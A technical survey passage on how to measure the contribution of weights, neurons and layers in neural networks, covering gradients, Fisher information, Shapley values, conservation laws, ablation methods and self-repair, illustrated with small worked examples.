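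One might object that nobody deliberately rescales a network before measuring its gradients. But training does not bring all equivalent networks to the same scale. Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks*, consider training in infinitely small steps, with no penalty on the size of the weights. For each hidden neuron, the sum of its squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights then stays constant throughout training. This difference is 4 − 9 = −5 in the original example and 400 − 0.09 = 399.91 in the rescaled one, so training cannot turn one into the other. The initial weights therefore continue to affect the relative sizes of the gradients. Real training takes finite steps and often penalises large weights, so the difference may drift. (The same symmetry has a more useful consequence, which is that the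 total of weight times gradient is the same on both sides of a hidden neuron.)

The gradient correctly depends on scale, because it describes the effect of changing a weight by a small fixed amount, and adding 0.01 to a weight of 0.3 is a much larger relative change than adding it to a weight of 3. Gradient descent therefore depends on scale too. *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) shows that two networks that differ only by rescaling can compute very different functions after a single training step. In the one-neuron example with a target of 5, a step of size 0.01 reduces the original network's output from 6 to 5.87, but reduces the rescaled network's output from 6 to 2.00 because it takes a from 0.3 to 0.1.

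Second derivatives also depend on scale. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows that rescaling a ReLU network can make the loss around a minimum curve arbitrarily sharply without changing the function. Optimal Brain Damage avoids this problem because its saliency is half the second derivative times the squared weight. With a target of 6, the saliency of w is 9 × 4/2 = 18 before rescaling and 0.09 × 400/2 = 18 afterwards.

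### Differentiating the output instead of the loss

Differentiating the output instead of the loss removes the target from the gradient calculation. *Memory Aware Synapses* (Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues, 2017) does this for lifelong learning, in which a network learns one task after another and tends to forget the earlier ones. The method averages the size of each weight's output gradient over many inputs, then penalises changes to the weights with high averages when the network trains on the next task. It uses the output because loss gradients are close to zero after training and output gradients do not require labels.

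Aljundi and colleagues suggest differentiating the sum of the squared outputs, which avoids a separate backward pass for each output. This amounts to using a squared-error loss with a target of zero, so it brings back a factor similar to the error. In a network with one output y, the derivative of y² is 2y times the gradient of y, so the score is zero for any input where y is zero, however strongly the weights affect y.

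Muriithi, Thapar and Berndt (2026), in *Parameter-Level Attribution of Symmetry in Trained Networks Though Parameter-Wise Functional Sensitivity*, give a more general definition. The functional sensitivity of a weight at an input is the derivative of the network's outputs with respect to that weight. To give each weight a single score, they square these derivatives, average them over the outputs and a set of test inputs, and take the square root. Because they square before averaging, a weight that raises the output for some inputs and lowers it for others does not score zero.

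This score does not depend on the target, but Muriithi and colleagues note that it still depends on the scale of the weights. Multiplying a weight by λ in a rescaling that preserves the network's function divides the weight's sensitivity by λ. They correct for this later. Their main aim is to find weight changes that together would alter the learned function in a desired way, such as rotating it. Many combinations may do this equally well, so they choose the one for which the products of weight change and sensitivity are smallest overall. Rescaling leaves these products unchanged, because the weight change grows by the same factor as the sensitivity shrinks. How they divide a particular change among the weights therefore doesn't depend on scale, but the sensitivity itself is still not a scale-free measure of importance.

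Their experiments also show that these derivatives can be reliable only near the weights where they were computed. They trained a small classifier to separate a disc from the ring around it, then moved its weights in the direction that should rotate the learned function. The function rotated as predicted when they recomputed the direction at every step, but it could differ substantially from the prediction when they kept using the initial direction.

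Fisher information, a measure from statistics, is another score that needs no target. It applies to networks whose outputs define probabilities. For each input, one takes the derivative of each possible answer's log probability with respect to a weight, squares it, and averages the squares using the network's own probabilities for the answers. Averaging the result over the inputs gives the diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix for that weight. Chaudhry and colleagues show that the full matrix F also determines how much a small change d in the weights alters the predictions. The change in the predictions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is approximately ½dᵀFd.

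Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, write the Fisher matrix for common losses as a product of output gradients and the curvature of the loss with respect to the output, neither of which contains the true label. For squared error the curvature is 1, so the diagonal entry for a weight is the squared gradient of the output with respect to that weight, averaged over the inputs. Hassibi and Stork in effect used the same matrix, because they dropped the part of the second derivatives that contains the output error. They did this even when pruning had made that error too large to ignore.

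Many implementations use what Kunstner and colleagues call the empirical Fisher, which replaces the average over the network's own predictions with the gradient for the correct label. This replacement brings the error back. In the cat and dog example, let g be the derivative of the score gap with respect to some weight. When the network assigns 50% to cat, both versions equal 0.25g². At 99%, the true Fisher falls to 0.0099g² because the probabilities respond less to a change in the scores. The empirical version is 0.0001g² if the label is cat and 0.98g² if it is dog.

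Near a good minimum, where the predictions approach the labels, both versions approach zero, but in this example one is already 99 times the other. Chaudhry and colleagues defend the empirical version by arguing that the two behave similarly there. They also argue that the empirical Fisher vanishes at any minimum because the loss gradient does, but this holds only if the gradient vanishes for each example separately. If two examples have gradients of 1 and −1, the gradients average to zero, but their squares average to 1.

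The difference matters somewhat in practice. Elastic weight consolidation, a widely used method for lifelong learning, penalises changes to each weight in proportion to its Fisher entry. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 as a sequence of five two-class tasks. Their average accuracy at the end was 69.5% without the penalty, 83.3% with the empirical Fisher and 84.9% with the exact Fisher. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.7 points or more, so the penalty almost certainly helps, but the advantage of the exact version is less certain. On the easier MNIST digits, all the versions reached about 99%.

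### The idle block again

Researchers often call these scores "importance". *FGGM* (2026), for example, uses the diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix to quantify each weight's importance for a task. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) cites a result that the output-gradient scores in *Memory Aware Synapses* approximate the square root of the Fisher information. For the three-block network, this relation is exact if the loss is squared error and the input is x = 1.

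| Block | Output gradient of its weight | Fisher entry | Change in output when the block is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | −3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | −1.5 |

None of these numbers depends on the target, but the idle block still has the largest output gradient and the largest Fisher entry. Both scores rank the blocks in the opposite order to a ranking by the effect of removing them.

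This is the right answer for lifelong learning. If training on a new task moved w2 from 0 to 1, the output would double from 4.5 to 9, whereas the same increase in w1 would raise it only to 6. Protecting w2 therefore helps preserve the function, even though deleting block 2 now would change nothing.

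## What it can mean for a component to contribute to a function

The scores in the last section describe how strongly the output responds to a change in a weight, and they rank an idle block first. In 2016, two groups of researchers studying which parts of an input lead a network to its answer pointed out that this kind of response differs from a contribution.

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, trained a network to sort newsgroup messages into 20 topics, then scored each word in two ways. Sensitivity analysis uses the squared gradient of the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the topic's score backwards through the network, giving each neuron a share in proportion to what it supplied, so that the words' shares add up to the topic's score. The squared gradients add up to the squared length of the gradient, which Arras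 and colleagues note is not directly related to the amount of evidence for the topic.

They then deleted words and measured the network's accuracy. In messages the network had classified correctly, deleting the words with the largest squared gradients lowered the accuracy faster than deleting random words, so the gradients were informative. Deleting the words with the highest relevance lowered it faster still. In misclassified messages, deleting the words with the lowest relevance improved the accuracy, because a negative relevance marks a word that counts against the correct topic. Squared gradients are never negative, so they cannot identify such words.

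Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, built a tool to check which parts of a road image a self-driving car's network uses for steering. They avoid gradients because a neuron with a large gradient may contribute little. For a network without biases (constants that a layer adds to its results), they define a pixel's contribution by multiplying the weights along each path from the pixel to the last layer, adding the products, and multiplying the sum by the pixel's value. The sum over paths is the derivative of the last layer's total activation with respect to the pixel, so the only difference between this contribution and a gradient is the factor of the pixel's own value. A pixel with a value of zero contributes nothing, however large its gradient. (The fast algorithm they actually run uses activations in place of the weights, so its results can differ from this definition.)

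### Four notions of contribution

"Contribution" can mean at least four things for a component inside a network, and the three-block network is simple enough to compute all of them. Let v(S) be the output at x = 1 when only the blocks in the set S are on and the others pass their input along unchanged. Block 2 never makes a difference, so four values are enough:

v(none) = 1, v(1) = 3, v(3) = 1.5, v(1 and 3) = 4.5

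A block's removal effect on the output is how much the output falls when we turn that block off and leave the others on. It is 3 for block 1 and 1.5 for block 3, as in the table in the last section.

To find the effect of adding a block alone, we instead start with every block off. Turning on only block 1 raises the output from 1 to 3, an effect of 2, and turning on only block 3 raises it from 1 to 1.5, an effect of 0.5. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the same two formulas for a model's input features, in a framework that covers 26 explanation methods.

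The amount a block writes is what it adds to the signal in the ordinary forward pass. Block 1 writes 2 and block 3 writes 1.5.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. For a network, one switches the blocks on one at a time, records how much each of them raises the output, and averages over all possible orders. For n blocks, the formula is

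φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of blocks that do not include block i, and |S| is the number of blocks in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the blocks in S come before block i. Block 1 comes before block 3 in half of the orders, where it adds 2, and after block 3 in the other half, where it adds 3, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.5. Block 3 adds 0.5 when it comes before block 1 and 1.5 when it comes after, so its Shapley value is 1.

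| Block | Removal effect on the output | Effect of adding it alone | Amount it writes | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Sum | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

All four notions give the idle block zero and put block 1 ahead of block 3.

### The interaction between blocks 1 and 3

Switching off all three blocks lowers the output from 4.5 to 1, a change of 3.5. The removal effects add up to 4.5, which is 1 too many. Multiplying out the brackets in (1 + 2)(1 + 0)(1 + 0.5) shows where the extra 1 comes from:

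y = 1 + 2 + 0.5 + 1

The first 1 is the input, which reaches the output through the shortcuts. The 2 is what block 1 adds to the input, and the 0.5 is what block 3 would add without block 1. The last 1 is the interaction, w1 × w3, which is the part of the signal that passes through both blocks. It disappears if either block is turned off.

In this network, the four notions differ only in how they count the interaction. The removal effects count it twice, once for each block. The effects of adding each block alone leave it out, so they sum to only 2.5. The amount written by block 3 includes all of it, because block 3 comes later and works on a signal that block 1 has already enlarged. The Shapley values split it equally between the two blocks.

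Which one to use depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to delete block 1 needs to know that the output would fall by 3, and it does not matter that the effects of different blocks overlap. Someone who wants to divide the change of 3.5 among the blocks needs values that add up to 3.5.

Another limitation of the amounts written is that they depend on how the network computes its function, not only on the function and the effect of switching blocks off. If blocks 1 and 3 swapped places, the network would still compute 4.5x, and the removal effects and Shapley values would stay the same, but block 3 would write 0.5 and block 1 would write 3.

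Covert and colleagues list the properties that make the Shapley value attractive. The values sum to the difference between v with everything on and v with everything off. Two components that make the same difference to every set get the same value, and a component that never makes a difference gets zero. If v is the sum of two measures, such as accuracy on two sets of images, each component's value is the sum of its values for the two. No other way of dividing the total has all these properties. The Banzhaf value weights every set of other components equally, instead of every order. Its values here are also 2.5, 0 and 1, but in general they do not sum to the total.

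The main disadvantage of Shapley values is the amount of computation they require. Measuring removal effects takes one extra evaluation per component, while computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating v on every possible set of components, which is over a million sets for 20 components.

### Shapley values in trained networks

Researchers therefore estimate Shapley values from a sample of orders. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) did this for Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places in an image). It used accuracy as v, which would not work for a gradient method, because a very small change to a weight usually changes none of the classifier's answers. Removing the ten filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made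 no difference.

Ghorbani and Zou state that the values sum to the accuracy of the full network, without subtracting the accuracy of the network with every filter off. In the three-block network, this would make the total 4.5 instead of 3.5. The difference hardly matters for their classifier, because guessing among 1,000 classes is right about 0.1% of the time.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers, each containing eight alternative subnetworks called experts. Sampling 1,000 orders of the 256 experts took just under nine days on one graphics processor. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the values in lifelong learning to rank neurons when the network can keep only some of them for each task.

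### Absent states, inputs and distances

All these measurements depend on choices that the network does not determine. According to Covert and colleagues, every explanation based on removal must specify how to remove something, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the results. The removal effect, the effect of adding a component alone and the Shapley value are different summaries, but all three require a definition of the component's absent state, a set of inputs and a way to compare outputs.

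An absent state replaces a component that is off. In the three-block network, an absent block adds zero. Suppose again that block 2 added 5 to every input, making the output 12. Replacing the 5 with zero would lower the output by 7.5, but replacing it with the block's average result would change nothing, because the average is also 5. Ghorbani and Zou replace an absent filter's output with its average, so a filter with a constant output gets a value of zero even if later layers depend on that constant.

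The absent state can also come from another input. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses a Shapley calculation to divide an attention head's importance among three players: its queries, keys and values. Each player uses information from the original prompt when present and from a contrasting prompt when absent. The three shares add up to the difference between using the original prompt for all three players and using it for none.

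The choice of inputs matters because a component can be essential for some and have no effect for others. If block 3 computes h + 0.5 × max(0, h), its removal effect on the output is 1.5 at x = 1 and zero at x = −1. Dixit and colleagues found similar differences between tasks in Mixtral, which a single number for an expert's contribution would not show. The earliest layers mattered for every task they tried, but arithmetic also relied heavily on the middle layers, which contributed very little to naming capital cities.

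Removal effects, like gradients, can cancel when averaged over inputs. In the original network, removing block 1 lowers the output by 3 at x = 1 and raises it by 3 at x = −1. These effects average to zero, although the block triples every input. Averaging the size of the change avoids this cancellation but requires choosing a distance between outputs.

Whether a component contributes to a classifier can depend on which distance we use to compare outputs. In a cat-or-dog classifier, a component that adds 10 to both scores has a large effect on the scores but none on the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If removing a component lowers the probability of cat from 99% to 60%, the probabilities change but the answer is still cat, so the component's removal effect on the accuracy is zero.

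Dixit and colleagues studied a network that generates faces. Instead of reducing the output to one number, they computed a separate Shapley value for every pixel, giving each of the network's 1,987 filters a map of its contribution to the image. They then grouped filters with similar maps and switched off whole groups. Switching off the group for teeth changed an open smile to a closed one. A single distance between the two images would have measured how much the image changed, but would not have shown that the teeth were missing.

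### Redundant parts

None of these choices helps if the notion of contribution itself overlooks what a component does. Consider a function with two parts that can stand in for each other:

y = min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1

A network can compute the OR of two parts, a and b, with one ReLU neuron, as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). When both parts are 1, a small change to either leaves the output at 1, so the output's gradient with respect to each part is zero. Setting either part to zero also leaves the output at 1, so removing one part alone has no effect. But setting both to zero reduces the output to 0.

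Here the gradient and the removal effect are both zero for each part. Someone who relied on either measure might conclude that neither part does anything, delete both, and lose the entire output. The Shapley value avoids this mistake. Whichever part is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each part one half.

However, a Shapley value of one half doesn't show whether the output depends on having both parts or whether either one is enough. The product y = ab, also with a = b = 1, requires both, but each part's Shapley value is still one half.

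| | y = min(1, a + b) | y = ab |
|---|---|---|
| Output gradient for each part | 0 | 1 |
| Removal effect of each part on the output | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing both parts | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of adding one part alone | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each part | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The interaction, measured as before by adding the parts, is −1 in the first function and 1 in the second. In both cases the Shapley value divides it equally and gives only the total for each part. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual contributions cannot show whether two neurons have overlapping functions, and suggest also analysing pairs of neurons.

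Their experiments show how much redundancy can vary. In small networks that recognise handwritten digits, they removed the 40 of 200 hidden neurons with the highest Shapley values. Networks trained with a penalty on large weights fell to chance accuracy, while those trained without one still got about half of the digits right, which suggests that their remaining neurons could better make up for the loss. In Mixtral's first layer, removing one particular expert reduced average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, but removing the other seven experts together did little damage.

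Redundancy also makes some shortcuts for estimating Shapley values risky. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, estimate values for the attention and feed-forward layers of two Llama 3 models and Mixtral. The top three layers account for 29% of the total in the smallest model and about 37% in the other two. To save computation, they remove at most four layers at once, and only adjacent ones. They accept that this inflates the values but maintain that the layers' order is still accurate.

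A small extension of the example shows that the ranking of the parts can change. Let y = min(1, a + b) + 0.1c, with a, b and c all equal to 1. The full Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. If we can remove only one part at a time, a and b appear to contribute nothing, and c ranks highest. For the same reason, we could undervalue layers that are far apart in a language model but back each other up. The main finding probably still holds, because removing just one of the top layers often reduced the models to random guessing.

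### Layers in series

Redundant parts do the same job, so the network can lose one and still produce its output. Layers in series pose the opposite problem, because the output depends on all of them. For example, suppose three layers without shortcuts multiply their inputs by 3, 1 and 1.5 in turn. For an input of 1, the activations are 1, 3, 3 and 4.5, as in the residual network, and the function is again y = 4.5x.

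Setting any of the three weights to zero makes the output zero, so each layer has a removal effect of 4.5, the entire output. This is true even of the middle layer, which only copies its input. The removal effects sum to 13.5, three times the output. Adding one layer while the other two are missing has no effect, because the missing layers still block the signal. In the Shapley calculation, only the last layer added changes the output, and each layer is last equally often, so each gets a third of the output, or 1.5.

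These shares depend only on the number of layers, so they would still be equal if the weights were 100, 1 and 0.045. Asking what share of the output belongs to each layer is like asking how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. The area needs both width and height, and doubling either one doubles it.

Choosing another absent state could give different shares. If an absent layer copied its input instead of returning zero, the removal effects would be 3, 0 and 1.5, the same as for the residual blocks. But copying is often impossible in a plain network, since a layer that turns a list of 1,000 numbers into a list of 10 cannot pass its input along unchanged. Even when the two lists have the same length, a later layer may have been trained on numbers with a different meaning.

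### Conservation of weight times gradient

The same equality affects a common gradient-based score, the weight multiplied by its gradient. In a ReLU network without biases, the scores of all the weights in any one layer add up to the network's output.

To prove this, multiply all the weights in one layer by a positive number c. The layer receives the same input as before, so its result becomes c times as large. ReLU preserves a positive factor, and so does multiplication by the later weights, so the output also becomes c times as large:

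f(cW) = c f(W)

Here W stands for the weights of the chosen layer. Now differentiate both sides with respect to c and set c to 1. On the left, each weight changes at a rate equal to its own value, so the chain rule gives the sum of the weights times their gradients. On the right, the derivative is f. Therefore

Σ (weight × output gradient) = output

The argument works for any layer, regardless of what it does. Liang, Poggio and colleagues prove a more general version in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017). They also note that summing over all L + 1 sets of weights in a network with L hidden layers gives L + 1 times the output.

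In the one-neuron network from the last section, a · ReLU(wx) with w = 2, a = 3 and x = 1, multiplying each weight by its gradient gives a score of 2 × 3 = 6 for w and 3 × 2 = 6 for a. The output is also 6. After the rescaling by 10, the scores are 20 × 0.3 and 0.3 × 20, which are still 6. Multiplying by the weight therefore removes the dependence on scale, but both layers get the same total, so it can't be used to rank them.

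Neurons within a layer can still have different scores. Adding a second hidden neuron with w = 1 and a = −1 lowers the output to 5. The incoming weights then have scores of 6 and −1, as do the outgoing weights. The score is positive for the neuron that raises the output and negative for the one that lowers it, and each layer's scores add up to 5.

Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, extend this result to networks with biases and to any scalar R that depends on the output, including the loss. They define a weight's synaptic saliency as the weight times the gradient of R with respect to that weight, and prove two conservation theorems for it.

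By the theorem for single neurons, the weights entering a hidden neuron, including its bias, have the same total saliency as the weights leaving it. Let z be the neuron's input and φ(z) its activation. The saliency of an incoming weight is the product of the weight, the activation it multiplies, and ∂R/∂z. These saliencies add up to z × ∂R/∂z, since the weights times their activations sum to z. The same calculation for the outgoing weights gives φ(z) × ∂R/∂φ(z). The two totals are equal because ReLU satisfies φ(z) = φ′(z)z.

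The theorem for whole networks applies to any set of weights whose removal would disconnect the input from the output, provided that removing only part of the set would not. The total saliency of such a set is always Σ y × ∂R/∂y, summed over the outputs. If the network has no biases, all the weights of a plain layer form such a set. If it has biases, the set must also include those of that layer and all later layers.

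If every layer has the same total score, a layer with a million weights has an average score a thousand times smaller than a layer with a thousand weights. A pruning method that deletes the lowest-scoring weights across the network can therefore delete the entire largest layer, which cuts off the signal. Tanaka and colleagues observed this in image classifiers with two established pruning methods that use related scores. They avoid it by pruning in 100 small rounds and recomputing the scores each time, since the scores in a layer rise as it shrinks.

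Batch normalisation is a common step that rescales each neuron's values across a batch of examples. This rescaling cancels the effect of multiplying the weights before it by a factor c, so the output doesn't change. The derivative with respect to c is therefore zero, and the total saliency of those weights becomes zero too, even if the network would fail without them.

### Why residual blocks can differ

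The signal can bypass a residual block's weights through the shortcut, so those weights alone do not separate the input from the output. The conservation theorem therefore applies only to the block and its shortcut together. In the three-block network, one can treat each shortcut as a connection with a fixed weight of 1 and calculate its score in the same way.

| Block | Weight × output gradient | Shortcut × output gradient | Total |
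|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |

The totals still equal the output, but the part that goes through the block can now vary. For the idle block, that part is zero and the shortcut accounts for the whole output. The score of each of the three weights also matches the effect of removing that weight on the output. The match is exact here because the output is linear in each weight.

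The shortcut also gives the block a natural off state, because the next block still receives a signal of the right size and format when this one is off. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi rely on this when they remove layers from language models. They keep the shortcut around each removed layer, and expect that removing the shortcut too would probably break the model completely. Every layer would then appear indispensable, as in the plain chain.

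The plain chain and the residual network compute the same function and have the same activations at every step. In both, the middle layer copies its input. The chain uses the middle weight to do this, so setting that weight to zero removes the whole output. In the residual network, the shortcut does the copying, so the output is 4.5 even though the middle weight is already zero, and none of the copying counts as the block's contribution.

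## Measuring contribution by removing or replacing components

A component's removal effect depends on what stands in for the component, and researchers use several different replacements.

The rest of the procedure is always the same. The experimenter runs the network on an input and records the network's output, then runs it again on the same input. In the second run, as soon as the network computes the component's output, the experimenter overwrites that output with a replacement, and the network computes everything downstream using the replacement. The removal effect is the difference between the network's outputs in the two runs.

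### What takes the component's place

Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zero. For a residual block, this is the same as skipping the block, because the next block then receives the same input that the skipped block received.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many inputs. This keeps what the component supplies on every input and removes only what varies between inputs.

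Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on an unrelated text. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses this method on attention heads. Activation patching instead takes the replacement from a matched input, such as a false statement that differs from a true one in a single fact. The replacement preserves what the two inputs share, so its effect measures the component's contribution to the difference between them.

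Resetting a layer changes its weights instead of its activations. It restores the random weights the layer had before training, so "absent" here means untrained.

In the three-block network, block 1 normally adds 2 to an input of 1. The replacements give very different results:

| What happens to block 1 | Block 1 adds | Output | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Zero ablation, or skipping the block | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
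| Mean ablation, if inputs average 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Patching from the input −1 | −2 | −1.5 | 6 |
| Resetting, if its weight started at 1.8 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0.3 |

All five outputs follow from the same rule, 1.5 × (1 + what block 1 adds). Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, generalise this observation. For a matched pair of inputs, they place every replacement on a single axis, where the component's own value is at 1, its value on the partner input is at −1, and the midpoint is at 0. A replacement value v is then at

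λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is the midpoint and Δ is the partner value minus the component's own value. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 for a true statement and −5 for its false partner. Zero is halfway between them, so zero ablation removes exactly the information that separates the two. If the values are 5 and 3 instead, zero is at −4, far beyond the value for the false statement. Zero ablation is therefore a much stronger intervention for the second pair, although the experimenter did the same thing both times. Mean ablation is roughly neutral on average, according to Ahmad and colleagues, but not for each pair.

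### Resetting layers to their initial weights

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, tested which layers of a trained image classifier matter. They reset one layer at a time to its weights from before training and measured the test error without retraining. They called a layer "ambient" if the error hardly rose and "critical" if it rose a lot. In a second test, they gave the layer new random weights from the distribution used to initialize it.

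Their simplest network had three hidden layers of 256 neurons and classified MNIST digits. Giving any layer new random weights reduced the network to guessing. Resetting a layer to the random weights it had before training, however, substantially reduced accuracy only for the first layer. The other layers are necessary, since the network fails when they have different random weights, but it can do without most of what they learned in training. A small resetting effect therefore means that the network depends little on how training changed the layer, not that the layer contributes little.

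Zhang and colleagues found that sensitivity to resetting dropped sharply after the first layer. They considered whether gradients that grow on their way back through the network could explain this, since training would then change the early layers more and could make them more sensitive. But in that case, sensitivity should decline gradually from layer to layer. The distance between a layer's initial and final weights also did not clearly predict its sensitivity.

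In residual networks, critical layers were spread through the network, and many blocks could even be given new random weights without much harm, probably because the shortcut carries most of the signal. Veit and colleagues had already found that deleting a residual block often does little damage. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues reset each block in turn, except the first in each stage, and also trained networks without any of the blocks they had reset.

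| Depth | Error of the full network | Average error with one block reset | Error when trained without these blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers | 34.74% | 38.54% | 41.50% |
| 101 layers | 32.78% | 33.84% | 41.50% |
| 152 layers | 31.74% | 32.42% | 41.50% |

In the deepest network, resetting one block adds only 0.7 percentage points to the error on average, which makes each block look almost dispensable, but training the network without any of these blocks adds nearly 10 points.

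### Skipping layers in language models

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, applied layer skipping to Llama and Qwen language models. Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B and ten maths word problems. They skipped one layer, let the rest of the model run, and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed:

relative change = ‖c − c′‖ / ‖c‖

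Here c is what the later layer normally adds to the signal, and c′ is what it adds after the skip. In the three-block network, skipping block 1 reduces what block 3 adds from 1.5 to 0.5, a relative change of 0.67, while skipping the idle block changes nothing.

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of Llama strongly affected the layers after it, but skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers. They report the largest change across all text positions and problems, so averaging did not hide a few strong effects in the second half, though ten problems is a small sample.

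The later layers were still about as important as the earlier ones for predicting the current token (a word or part of a word). To test the effect on later tokens, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to a certain position in the text and measured the changes after that position. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had hardly any effect there, except for a few layers at the very end. The researchers conclude that these layers mostly refine the current prediction and do not compute intermediate results for later use.

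Measuring how much each layer writes, relative to the signal it receives, would have given a different result. This amount drops sharply around the middle of the model, although the later layers still matter for the current token. The effect of removing layers also depends on the task. Csordás and colleagues cite Gromov and colleagues, who found that removing half of a model's layers had little effect on a general knowledge test but a larger effect on mathematics.

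### Mistakes in what is removed and what is measured

An ablation can also remove the wrong thing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code for removing attention heads from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Each attention layer places the results of its heads side by side in a list, then multiplies the list by a matrix called the output projection. Removing a head requires zeroing its part of the list before this multiplication. The code instead zeroed a slice of the same size afterwards, when every entry could already mix the results of all 12 heads.

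For example, suppose two heads output 3 and 1, and the projection returns their sum and difference, 4 and 2. Removing the first head by zeroing its output before the projection gives 1 and −1. Zeroing the first entry after the projection gives 0 and 2, which does not match the result of removing either head.

Huang compared the two versions on a copying task, in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The faulty version runs without an error and produces a plausible ranking, so the mistake is easy to miss.

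With the corrected method, Huang chose the top five heads on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads. But the evidence that these heads matter specifically for copying was weak (p = 0.078) and became weaker in a larger run (p = 0.274). They may matter for language modelling in general.

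Huang used log probabilities because a model can become less confident without becoming less accurate, as in the cat-or-dog example. This matters on the copying task, where GPT-2 got 99.5% of the examples right. On a set of addition problems, GPT-2's accuracy was already 0%, so removing components could not lower it.

Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, found a similar problem in models that write out their reasoning before answering. The reasoning usually contains the answer, so the model predicts the final answer tokens with near certainty, and removing a head barely changes the loss on those tokens. Mishra pruned heads from two models with 1.5 billion parameters. When he chose the heads by these changes, the models scored 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points lower on maths problems than when he chose them by changes in the loss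 on the reasoning. The results for two larger models were too noisy to show whether they have the same problem.

### Activations the network does not normally produce

Zeroing a component may create a combination of activations that the network never encountered in training. Some of the measured effect may then come from this unfamiliar combination rather than from losing what the component normally does. Huang acknowledges this limitation and did not check the results with mean or resample ablation.

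Layer normalisation is one way in which an artificial state can distort the result. Before a transformer computes its scores for the next token, it divides the signal by a number S that is proportional to the signal's overall size. Removing a component often makes the signal smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains is amplified. If no later component intervenes, the score of the correct token changes by

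(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

A head's direct effect is what it adds to this score without going through later components. Suppose the original score is 15 and a head's direct effect is 0.5. Removing the head leaves 14.5, which is then multiplied by S/S′. If S/S′ is 1.02, the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. If S/S′ is 1.04, the score rises by 0.08, so a helpful head appears harmful.

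Rushing and Nanda observed this in Pythia-160M when they ablated a head on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. Resample ablation amplified the remaining signal on 91% of these tokens, mean ablation on 99% and zero ablation on 100%. Zero-ablating another head in the last layer sometimes raised the correct token's score, even though the head had been contributing to it.

### Later components that compensate

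Normalisation is only part of self-repair, in which changes downstream make up for some of what an ablation removes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model is missing, another can compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have been expected to produce such compensation.

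Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair as

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the component's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 directly but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair has been found in several families of models on ordinary text, mostly for heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, sometimes exceeding the direct effect. Normalisation may account for about 30% of it. Small groups of neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output account for some of the rest.

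A fixed component can produce self-repair, even though the word "repair" suggests that the network reacts to damage. Suppose one component adds a to the output, and a later one reads a and adds −0.6a. With a = 1, the output is 0.4. Setting a to zero lowers the output by only 0.4, although the first component contributes 1 directly, so self-repair is 0.6. The later component applies the same rule in both cases. The drop of 0.4 correctly measures the first component's total effect on the output, but not its direct contribution.

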